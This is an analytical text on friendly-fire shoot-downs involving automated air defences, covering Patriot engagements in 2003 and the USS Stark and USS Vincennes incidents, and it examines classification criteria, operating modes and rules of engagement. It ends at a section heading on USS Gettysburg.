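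A crew may reasonably fire at an unidentified drone, because shooting down a friendly one kills nobody on board. If only lives count, even a small chance that the contact is an enemy justifies the shot. But a crew or a program that learns to fire at anything slow, low and silent will eventually fire on a friendly helicopter with a broken transponder. Commanders can reduce this danger by giving friendly drones their own routes and times, and by keeping helicopters out of them. That requires planning for every flight, and it fails when a drone loses its control link and leaves its route.

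## Letting software classify the target: the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Unlike the American pilots who saw the helicopters they shot down over Iraq in 1994, the crew of a Patriot missile battery works from symbols on a screen that software has already sorted into classes. Patriot is the US Army's main long-range defence against aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews mistook two friendly jets for missiles and shot them down, killing three people.

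### From motion to class

Patriot's computer classifies a track largely by how it moves. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists speed, range, altitude and angle of descent among the measurements it uses. The computer also takes a missing IFF reply into account, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the published summary of a British inquiry into one of the shoot-downs. Besides aircraft, the classes include ballistic missiles, which fall towards a target on a high arc, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions and so threaten the battery.

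In the 2003 campaign, a track's class largely determined what a Patriot crew could do about it. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, so a crew had little reason to fire at a track labelled "aircraft". The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence at a track labelled "anti-radiation missile". Ballistic missiles left the least time to respond, and batteries could engage them in automatic mode.

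Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic one, in which an operator must authorise each launch. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. This description comes from *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

When the software misclassifies a friendly jet, the jet becomes a permitted target and there is less time for anyone to notice the mistake.

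The British inquiry found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide. Criteria this broad can also fit an aircraft. Suppose one type of missile dives at 20 to 40 degrees at 200 to 300 metres per second, and another comes in at 2 to 10 degrees at 600 to 900 metres per second. A program with a single set of limits wide enough for both would accept any angle from 2 to 40 degrees and any speed from 200 to 900 metres per second. A jet descending at 3 degrees at 230 metres per second would fall within these limits, although it matches neither type of missile.

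Separate limits for each missile type would exclude that jet until someone added a slow missile with a shallow descent. Each new type can only enlarge the set of friendly flights that look hostile. The published summary doesn't explain how Patriot's program combined its limits, but it says the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

### Tornado ZG710

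At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Most accounts give the date as 22 March, which it still was in Britain. The second jet, ZG710, had just begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres).

A US Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen showed one coming directly towards them. The battery interrogated the track by IFF and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. They launched, and the missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The Cove gives three minutes from the classification to the jet's destruction, which includes the missile's flight.

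Both the battery and the Tornado had IFF problems. The battery's interrogator for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the crew had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Ground staff had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started and found it in order, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the jet answered any interrogation during the mission. It concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments might not show. The airmen could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF only if they had known that theirs had failed.

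The inquiry counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, but they may have mattered less than that suggests. If the power failure disabled the whole transponder, the jet could not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had no data link of their own and reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry uses "autonomous" operation to mean this isolation, not firing without a person.

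The summary doesn't include the operating mode. According to the summary, the crew launched the missile and had time to decide, which suggests that a person chose to fire. Hawley's account implies that Patriot units were using automatic mode at the time, in which case the crew may instead have decided not to stop the launch. In either mode, the crew saw the wrong label and had a minute to question it.

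US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The command found no negligence and disciplined nobody.

### An F/A-18 and a missile that did not exist

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Patriot could still pick a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

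On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying near Karbala in central Iraq in one of two US Navy F/A-18C Hornets returning to the carrier USS *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the sequence of events from Central Command's summary. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the air defence command centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also reported a missile, and its crew concluded that the missile was aimed at them and the troops they were defending. With both batteries and the centre in agreement, the operators became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real.

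The two batteries' reports were probably not independent. Hawley says electromagnetic interference had caused the system to produce a false ballistic missile track. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that such interference could occur when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft and their pulses created false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If that happened here, both batteries could have reported a missile because both were following White's jet, and the operators would have treated one error as two pieces of evidence.

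Accounts differ on whether the command centre ordered the battery to fire. The Washington Post reports that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary, which says the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and that two missiles then launched. It adds that someone had violated the procedures for obtaining that status. In Hawley's account, the tactical director, the officer in charge at the centre, said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Hawley thinks the director either did not know the mode or forgot it under pressure.

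A person's order therefore triggered the launch, though that person did not intend to fire and the target on the screen was not an aircraft. Hawley doubts that the crew knew they had engaged an F/A-18. The PAC-3, the newer of Patriot's two interceptors, uses its own seeker as it nears the target. In his account, the seeker had no ballistic missile to find, so it locked onto the jet.

White radioed that he had seen two missiles launch. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds, his father said after speaking to Navy officials. None of these accounts includes how long the operators had before the launch or whether White's IFF was working. Even a perfect IFF reply might not have helped, because the false track may not have been where the jet was.

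An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight. With less than ten seconds between launch and impact, the director would have had to recognise almost at once that he had fired and that the missile on his screen did not exist. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

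Between the two shoot-downs, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery. Ding dates this to 25 March and NBC to 24 March. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot thought it was an enemy battery. Ding writes that the missile destroyed the battery, but NBC reports damage to its radar. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) says nobody was hurt.

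The Patriot did not fire, and there is no evidence in these accounts that its software had classified the F-16 as a missile. But the incident illustrates another problem with unreliable classification. Ding writes that Patriot radars locked onto friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying in the airspace they covered. A pilot whose aircraft is locked onto has about as little information as the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, with only a warning of being targeted and little time to identify the source.

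### Four explanations

Central Command attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its transponder, and the British inquiry agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The Defense Science Board said that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" across the campaign, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. But a safe system has to tolerate broken transponders, since some will always break, and a faulty transponder doesn't explain why a ballistic missile track appeared when there was no missile.

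The British inquiry put more weight on the broad criteria, and the record of the campaign supports it. Patriots fired in 11 engagements, nine of them against real ballistic missiles. The other two were against the F/A-18, which was mistaken for a ballistic missile, and the Tornado, which was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile. So the only target that a Patriot crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile was a friendly aircraft. Ding cites an earlier finding by the defence analyst Paul Scharre that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for such missiles, but that nobody had fixed the problem or taught operators about it.

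Poor communications explain the loss of the Tornado better than the loss of White's F/A-18. The British inquiry thought that a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose transponder wasn't working. The operators who engaged the F/A-18 were in contact with one another, which made them more confident in their mistake. A data link would have helped them only if it had carried evidence from another kind of source, such as the jet's own report of its position.

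The Defense Science Board also pointed to the number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of some 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for an error, and a failure rate of one in a million would have produced two or three accidents. Most flights never came near most batteries, so there were fewer chances and the true failure rate per encounter must have been higher.

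Patriots shot down about one in every 20,000 friendly flights, yet two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friends. (Ding gives 25 per cent, but he counts the F-16 incident, in which no Patriot fired.) If Iraq had launched 200 ballistic missiles and nothing else had changed, about 1 per cent of engagements would have been against friends. The Board similarly wrote that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for a war with 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

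The number of flights explains why a rare error was likely to kill someone, but not what the error was. It also makes the broad criteria harder to defend, because when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, most of what they classify as a threat will be friendly too.

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, McCarthy (2013) argues against looking for a single cause. McCarthy treats an accident as a failure of the controls meant to keep a whole organisation safe, and asks why each control was missing or did not work. This approach suits the Tornado case well. The airmen followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. A working transponder would have saved the jet, and tighter criteria, a different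 route or a few more seconds' delay might have. However, this kind of account can spread blame so widely that nobody knows what to fix first.

### What Hawley found in the crews

Crew training mattered in both shoot-downs, and Hawley had warned about it long before. Patriot took its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley writes that a very high tolerance for mistakes made sense there. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are more ambiguous. Early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army told units not to use it when Patriot entered service in 1984.

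Patriot crews then used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident, despite anecdotal reports of near-misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the problems people have supervising automated air defences. The Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. After the 2003 accidents, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened.

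By his account, pre-war training was mostly rote drills. Crews learned the steps of an engagement well enough to qualify for duty, and learned to trust the system without question. The British inquiry similarly found that crews were trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crew that shot down ZG710 were fully trained by that standard, but they had practised on generic threats and had little experience of recognising false alarms.

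The job also makes it hard to stay vigilant. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has watched the system get it right for weeks has a minute to work out why it might be wrong. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

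He recommends that crews start by assuming the system can be wrong, and learn from experience when to trust it. They should train on difficult and ambiguous cases and stay in the job long enough to become experts. He recommends that developers test designs with skilled operators while there is still time to change them. He also criticises the automatic mode for having few points at which an operator can influence an engagement without taking it over.

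Ding is less hopeful than Hawley about training. He argues that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to override Patriot's classifications, and he blames a development process in which users were consulted only when the design was nearly finished. Hawley agrees about the process, so they differ mainly on how much a better crew could have done.

A better crew could probably have done a good deal to prevent these two accidents. The British inquiry judged that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. An expert might have known that a jet starting its descent can briefly look like a missile, and waited for part of the minute. In the F/A-18 case, anyone who knew the operating mode could have foreseen what the order to bring launchers to ready would do. Ding's argument is stronger as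 a case against relying on such expertise in every battery, every night.

### The argument for keeping the automation

One argument against slowing Patriot down is that it would let real missiles through. In 2003 the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused damage or loss of life. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

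A rough calculation shows how little time a ballistic missile leaves. Ignoring air resistance, a missile launched at 45 degrees to land at distance $R$ is in flight for

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{g}}$$

A missile travelling 150 km takes about 175 seconds to reach its target. Suppose the radar needs 45 seconds after launch to establish a track, and the interceptor must launch a minute before impact. That leaves 70 seconds to decide. One operator could examine a single missile in that time and perhaps ask another unit about it. If ten arrive together and each check takes 20 seconds, the operator can approve only three engagements before it is too late to intercept the other missiles.

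Hawley supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, one with more missiles than people can handle, and warns that operators who distrust the system too much can also get people killed. The Board likewise wanted more operator control but recognised that heavy attacks require the system to run automatically. Both think the level of automation should depend on the attack, and that Patriot's level in 2003 suited an attack with many more missiles than Iraq was firing.

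Any rule that depends on the software's classification of a target can fail when that classification is wrong. Allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles and requiring approval for everything else could have protected the Tornado, but it would not have protected White, because the false track was classified as a ballistic missile.

The size of the attack is a better guide. A lone missile track in airspace full of friendly jets is more likely to be false, and easier to check, than one of twenty arriving at once. The difficult case is a large missile attack while many friendly aircraft are in the air, because operators have the least time to check each track and many aircraft could be mistaken for missiles. The Board expected future wars to bring such attacks.

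### What changed afterwards

The quickest change came after White's death, when the US Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles and said it effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to engage, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence.

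The Army reported improvements to the software that identifies and classifies tracks and matches them between sensors. It also added satellite radio at battalion level to connect battalions with the headquarters that grant permission to fire. This would not by itself have fixed the communications problem in the Tornado case, which was between the battery and its battalion. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations.

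Training changed less than Hawley wanted. By 2017 crews were practising on incidents like those of 2003 and learning how to question a classification, but courses were not much longer, and operators still moved on before they became proficient. The Army had increased oversight of decisions to fire, and the Air Force still held the authority to fire. In tests of new software, Hawley writes, similar errors still occurred, especially when events departed from the script.

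It is harder to establish how crews use the automatic mode in 2026. Hawley's description is nine years old. Watts and Bode (2021), in *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue*, warn that public information on the automated features of air defences can be vague or even contradictory, and that what the rules of engagement let a crew do can't be inferred from a system's technical abilities. The loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026 doesn't clarify how crews use the mode, since the best-supported account attributes the loss to a fighter pilot rather than a Patriot.

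## Writing rules of engagement and choosing the operating mode

US Central Command found that the Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had followed their rules of engagement. An American inquiry found the same of the captain of USS *Vincennes*, who shot down an airliner in 1988. In both cases the rules let a crew fire in self-defence at something that appeared to be attacking. Few commanders would go to sea without such a rule, because they would have to wait for an enemy to fire first. The danger the rule poses to friendly forces and civilians depends on what counts as appearing to attack, and on whether a person or a program makes that judgement.

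### Hostile intent and identification

American rules of engagement start from a commander's right and duty of self-defence. Under the US standing rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or the people they protect. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force. Forces may respond to either, but the response must be necessary and in proportion to the threat.

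*JP 3-01* uses "positive identification" to mean identification from a contact's own characteristics, such as its appearance, radar emissions or IFF reply. A crew that sees hostile intent doesn't need positive identification to engage, so an unidentified aircraft can become a permitted target because of how it flies.

*Vincennes* fired in response to a hostile act and to perceived hostile intent on the same morning. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official American inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), lists the captain's reasons for first firing on Iranian gunboats: they had shot at the ship's helicopter, the crew had positively identified them as the boats that did so, and they then closed on the ship. The airliner had committed no hostile act, so the decision to shoot it down rested on its perceived intent, and the crew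 had misidentified it.

### Weapons control status and mode

A commander can also give a standing order, the weapons control status, that says how sure of a target's identity a unit must be before firing:

- **Free:** the unit may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly.
- **Tight:** the unit may fire only at contacts it has identified as hostile.
- **Hold:** the unit may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Navies often say "safe" instead, to avoid confusion with "hold fire", an order to stop shooting.

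The status sets the evidence required before firing, and the operating mode determines whether a person or the system starts it. The table shows how they combine for an unidentified jet that has shown no hostile intent.

| Status | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Operator may fire | Operator may approve the system's recommendation | System fires if its criteria are met |
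| Tight | Operator must not fire | Operator must refuse | System holds only if its criteria include a hostile label |
| Hold | Operator must not fire | Operator must refuse | System holds only if someone has blocked it from firing |

In the first two columns a person carries out the order, but in the last the order has no effect until someone turns it into a setting. Phalanx does not check a target's identity, so it cannot apply "tight" in automatic mode. Its crew has to take it out of automatic mode or block it from firing. One of the two Phalanxes on *Vincennes* was not working, and the crew had blocked the other from firing by setting "hold fire" while it was in automatic mode.

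The right of self-defence applies under all three statuses, so an order of "tight" protects an unidentified friend only until that friend appears to attack.

### Turning a rule into if-then statements

The crew of an Aegis ship controls much of the system through doctrine statements. Each statement sets conditions for a track and an action for the computer to take when a track meets them. The action can range from an alert to a missile launch, if the crew has chosen the fully automatic mode. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ships' manuals, calls for an explanation of how crews enter doctrine by hand to select the system's automatic reactions.

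*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the code in Aegis and Patriot as deterministic, which means its behaviour can in principle be fully specified. An officer can work out in advance how a statement will treat any given track, but not which aircraft will produce that track.

Take the rule "fire on aircraft showing hostile intent". No sensor measures intent, so whoever writes the statement has to replace it with things that a radar and an IFF interrogator can measure. An illustrative version might tell the computer to fire when all of these are true:

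- The aircraft is within 20 nautical miles (37 km).
- Its speed is above 300 knots (154 metres per second).
- Its height is below 15,000 feet (4,600 metres).
- It is closing, on a course that will take it within 5 nautical miles of the ship.
- It has not given a friendly military IFF reply.

An attacking fighter could satisfy all five. So could a friendly jet with a dead transponder returning to a nearby carrier, or a friendly fighter chasing a missile towards the ship with the wrong codes loaded. A neutral country's fighter that comes out to look at the ship could also qualify, because it has no friendly codes. An airliner at cruising height would not qualify, but one near a coastal airport could, because it has no military transponder and may be low and fast. The Airbus that *Vincennes* shot down was of a type that normally climbs at 350 to 370 knots, according to Fogarty.

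The officer could add a condition, such as requiring the aircraft to be using a targeting radar. This would spare the airliner and most of the friendly jets, but also any attacker that kept its radar off. The statement already misses an attacker that fires from 25 nautical miles, or one on course to pass 6 miles away that turns in at the last moment.

### USS *Stark*, 1987

In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, the frigate USS *Stark* was patrolling the Persian Gulf. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's inquiry (U.S. Navy, 2018) quotes the rules then in force. The Navy released it with the admiral's opinions blacked out. Commanders were responsible for taking all possible measures to protect their units, including against the imminent threat of attack. One line reads, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Crews had to keep asking unknown aircraft for their identity and intentions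 until they got a satisfactory answer or it was time for a sterner warning. Before the ship entered the Gulf, a briefer told its officers that a deliberate attack was unlikely but an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

At about 8.58 on the evening of 17 May, *Stark* detected an Iraqi Mirage fighter. From 9.01 the ship's crew tracked the jet continuously. Two minutes later, with the jet 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send the standard warning. The tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence in the captain's absence, answered, "No, wait." The operator had predicted that the jet would pass 4 nautical miles from the ship.

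At about 9.05 the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed for a minute or two. It launched its first Exocet missile at about 9.07. The crew sent their first radio warning at about 9.08, around the time of the second launch. The missiles hit within half a minute of each other at about 9.09, killing 37 sailors. *Stark* had not fired a weapon, launched a decoy or changed course.

The captain said that Phalanx was in manual mode, which puzzled unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* because the gun should have sounded an alarm even in that mode. The inquiry found that Phalanx was on standby throughout the attack, not in manual mode, which would probably explain why no alarm sounded. The gun also had a badly connected wire and had been intermittently failing one of its tests. The operator had gone to the toilet about 20 minutes before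 the attack, and the weapons control officer's console was unstaffed until after the first launch.

Automatic mode alone might not have saved *Stark*. The missiles came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, and the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the ship held its course rather than turning to a position from which Phalanx could fire.

An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that the captain was right to keep the gun out of automatic because strict rules of engagement aimed to prevent a diplomatic incident. That is reasonable for a gun that cannot recognise friendly aircraft, in a gulf full of neutral ones, but it doesn't explain the loss. Under those rules, the crew could still have staffed the consoles, turned the ship, prepared decoys and sent a warning at 43 miles. Sharp concluded that the ship's weapons could have defended it "without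 requiring the ship to absorb the first hit", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The rules already allowed *Stark* to fire first, so the attack doesn't prove that restrictive rules lose ships, although people often cite it as proof.

The illustrative if-then statement would not have done much better. The jet flew from 32.5 to 12 nautical miles away in about three minutes, a speed of very roughly 400 knots. At that speed, it crossed the 20-mile limit at about the time it launched the first missile. To fire before the jet could, the crew would need a limit of at least 38 miles, the nominal range of an Exocet. That limit would cover 3.6 times as much sea and include every airliner climbing or descending over it.

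### How the rules changed

A few days after the attack, Rear Admiral Harold Bernsen, who commanded the American ships in the Gulf, said they were on heightened alert but the rules had not changed. "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately," he said, according to The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987).

The rules changed soon afterwards. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in a letter attached to Fogarty's report that the revision clarified commanders' authority to protect themselves once an aircraft or ship showed hostile intent. It emphasised that a captain did not have to wait to be shot at. In September 1987 the United States also reissued a notice telling pilots over the Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves. The notice warned that aircraft that failed to respond,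 or flew in a threatening way, could be at risk.

The published inquiry omits nearly all of the revised text, so nobody outside the military can compare the two versions line by line. The public material suggests that the revision changed the emphasis of the rules more than what they permitted, since *Stark*'s captain could already have fired at an imminent threat. The fact that *Stark*'s captain and tactical action officer received reprimands and left the Navy may have mattered as much as the wording. Fogarty lists the *Stark* attack among the things on which the captain of *Vincennes* based his decision.

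### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Bandar Abbas was both a civilian and a military airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The ship's radar detected the Airbus at 47 nautical miles. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire and turned the firing key. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft about seven minutes after the radar detected it, killing all 290 people on board.

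Engineers recovered the ship's data tapes, and Fogarty compared them with what the crew remembered and reported.

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | A civilian code only | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Route | Inside its airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line | Off the usual line and moving into an attack position |

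The false military reply resulted from how an operator used the IFF controls. He selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The radar symbol moved towards the ship, but the interrogator still accepted replies from the area around the airfield. Unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried a reply from there to the ship. Later accounts generally attribute the reply to an F-14 on the ground, though Fogarty also considers an F-4 fighter or a C-130 transport possible.

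The reported descent is harder to explain, because no instrument showed one. A petty officer who passed information to the commanders called out falling heights over the internal radio while his own display must have shown them rising. Fogarty offers two explanations. The petty officer may have read out the range, which was falling, and listeners took it for height. Or he may have been convinced that he was tracking an F-14 and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief, which the Navy's medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". The figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit.

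The design of the displays made the mistake harder to catch. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show changes in a contact's height, but they showed the label "F-14", which an operator had attached by hand, so the most prominent display showed the crew's own conclusion. To check the height, an officer had to read a small block of text on a console. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence had a console directly in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without looking at it. Another officer jumped up and said that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

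In Fogarty's timeline, two crew members of the nearby frigate USS *Sides* recalled identifying the airliner as a civilian flight and telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing them. The frigate's captain judged the aircraft harmless for other reasons, including its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Some retellings say instead that he had recognised the airliner.

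Crowe's first public account repeated the errors of *Vincennes*'s crew, describing a fast, diving aircraft outside the air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Fogarty's findings contradicted him on each point. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, the leaked findings blamed the operators rather than Aegis.

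The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one report was decisive. He wrote that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted the same way. He told reporters that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight (*Los Angeles Times*, "Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew").

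If Crowe was right, correcting the operators' errors would not have been enough to prevent the engagement. The crew had labelled the contact an assumed enemy almost as soon as it left the coast, and would remove that label only if the aircraft gave them proof that it was not hostile. Its pilot did not know he had to prove this, and he probably was not listening to the distress frequency during the climb.

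Fogarty's own view was that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. That is true of a person reading the data, but a program might have fired sooner. When the airliner was 20 nautical miles away, it was flying at 360 knots and 10,000 feet and had given no friendly military reply. Its course was about 9 degrees off the direction to the ship. If the ship's own movement is ignored, it would have passed at a distance of

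$$d = R\sin\theta = 20 \times \sin 9^\circ \approx 3 \text{ nautical miles}$$

The airliner therefore met all five conditions of the illustrative statement, and an Aegis ship running that statement in automatic mode would have fired at 20 miles. Rogers had also planned to fire at that distance, but he held off because the aircraft was not using a radar. The ship launched its missiles when the aircraft was 10 miles away, roughly a minute and a half later than he had planned.

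A sixth condition, that the aircraft must be descending, would have saved Flight 655, because Aegis had its correct height throughout. But Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at that height could still have attacked within the next 9 miles. The Mirage that attacked *Stark* closed at very roughly 400 knots and was predicted to pass 4 miles from the ship. Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots and would have passed 3 miles from *Vincennes*. No setting based on speed and course alone could have reliably distinguished the attacker from the airliner.

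### Safe routes and separate zones

Planners can reduce the need to judge intent by giving friendly and civilian aircraft safe routes to fly. Airliners have airways, and military planners can set up temporary corridors for aircraft crossing their own side's defences, each with a set width, range of heights and period of use. Aircraft returning to a ship fly to an agreed point, approach at a set height and speed, and may make a particular turn that an enemy would not know about. A ship or fighter stationed near that point can check that nobody hostile is following them in.

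Separate zones for fighters and missiles also simplify the problem, because a missile crew has fewer friendly aircraft to recognise if friendly fighters stay out of the missile zone. The arrangement fails when a pilot chases an enemy into the missile zone or flies home through it because he is short of fuel. A ship's missile zone also moves with the ship. At 20 knots it travels 40 nautical miles during a two-hour flight, so a pilot who relies on the position given before take-off could enter the zone without realising it.

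Flight 655 was on a safe route, but this did little to identify it as an airliner. Airways covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters, and Iranian and Iraqi military aircraft sometimes followed them. The large display showed the airway as a single line although it was 20 nautical miles wide, and Rogers thought it unusual for an airliner to be 3 or 4 miles from the centre.

The timetable did not help identify the airliner either. The American command had sent its ships a list of civilian flights only five days earlier, and the identification supervisor checked it when the track appeared. It gave the flight's departure as 9.50 a.m., but the airliner had left 27 minutes late, at 10.17. Nobody had a way to tell the ship about the delay, and the control tower did not warn the pilot about the battle ahead.

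Even a good plan can't protect anyone if it doesn't reach the people on watch. In 2024, for example, a flight plan went unread aboard the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*.

Ordering an aircraft off its route can be dangerous in itself. On 8 June 1988 the frigate USS *Halyburton* challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered, turned as the ship directed, and nearly collided with another airliner. Fogarty criticised such warnings for not making clear which aircraft they were meant for. Some of the warnings to Flight 655 were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot would have had no reason to answer them. Fogarty recommended that ships include the aircraft's transponder code in their warnings, because its pilot would recognise it.

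### Permissive and restrictive rules

Those who favour permissive rules begin with the situation the captain faced. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, with a gun battle under way. Crowe argued that a commander in combat cannot clear up every ambiguity before acting. The danger was real, since Iranian fighters had flown during a naval battle in the same waters in April. A rule that requires positive identification lets an attacker shoot first whenever identification fails, which endangers the ship's crew.

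The case for restrictive rules is that most aircraft that look threatening are not attacking. In the month before the shoot-down, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft. Yet the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February. Even if Flight 655 had been an F-14, it would not necessarily have been about to attack.

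The people at risk under a permissive rule may also far outnumber those it protects. The 5 per cent threshold for firing Phalanx assumed 37 lives at risk on the ship and a friendly jet with a crew of two. If the contact might instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, firing reduces expected deaths only when the probability of an attack, $q$, satisfies

$$q > \frac{290}{37 + 290} \approx 0.89$$

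A captain cannot apply this exactly, because he doesn't know which friend or civilian the contact might be. But a ship beside a busy airport needs much stronger evidence before firing than one in the open ocean. *Vincennes* had also helped create its own emergency. It was in Iranian territorial waters when it fired, although its crew had said in radio warnings that it was in international waters.

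A navy can address both disasters by setting different rules for different actions and targets. *Stark*'s crew neglected steps that endangered nobody, such as sending warnings and preparing the ship, and a navy can require those early and often. It can also let a ship fire quickly at a missile skimming the sea, which no airliner resembles, while requiring more evidence before the ship fires at an aircraft at 10,000 feet. But if that aircraft is an attacker, waiting may let it launch a missile, which the ship then has to stop.

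Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He argued that any airliner could be on a suicide mission, so a civilian IFF code and a place in an airway were not enough to rule it out as a threat. He did propose that American forces treat aircraft from Iran as no threat if they crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Flight 655 could not have met that condition on its normal route, because its assigned height was 14,000 feet. Fogarty therefore also wanted airliners to climb to 25,000 feet over land before they crossed the water.

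## Supervising the weapon and stopping it: USS Gettysburg, 2024

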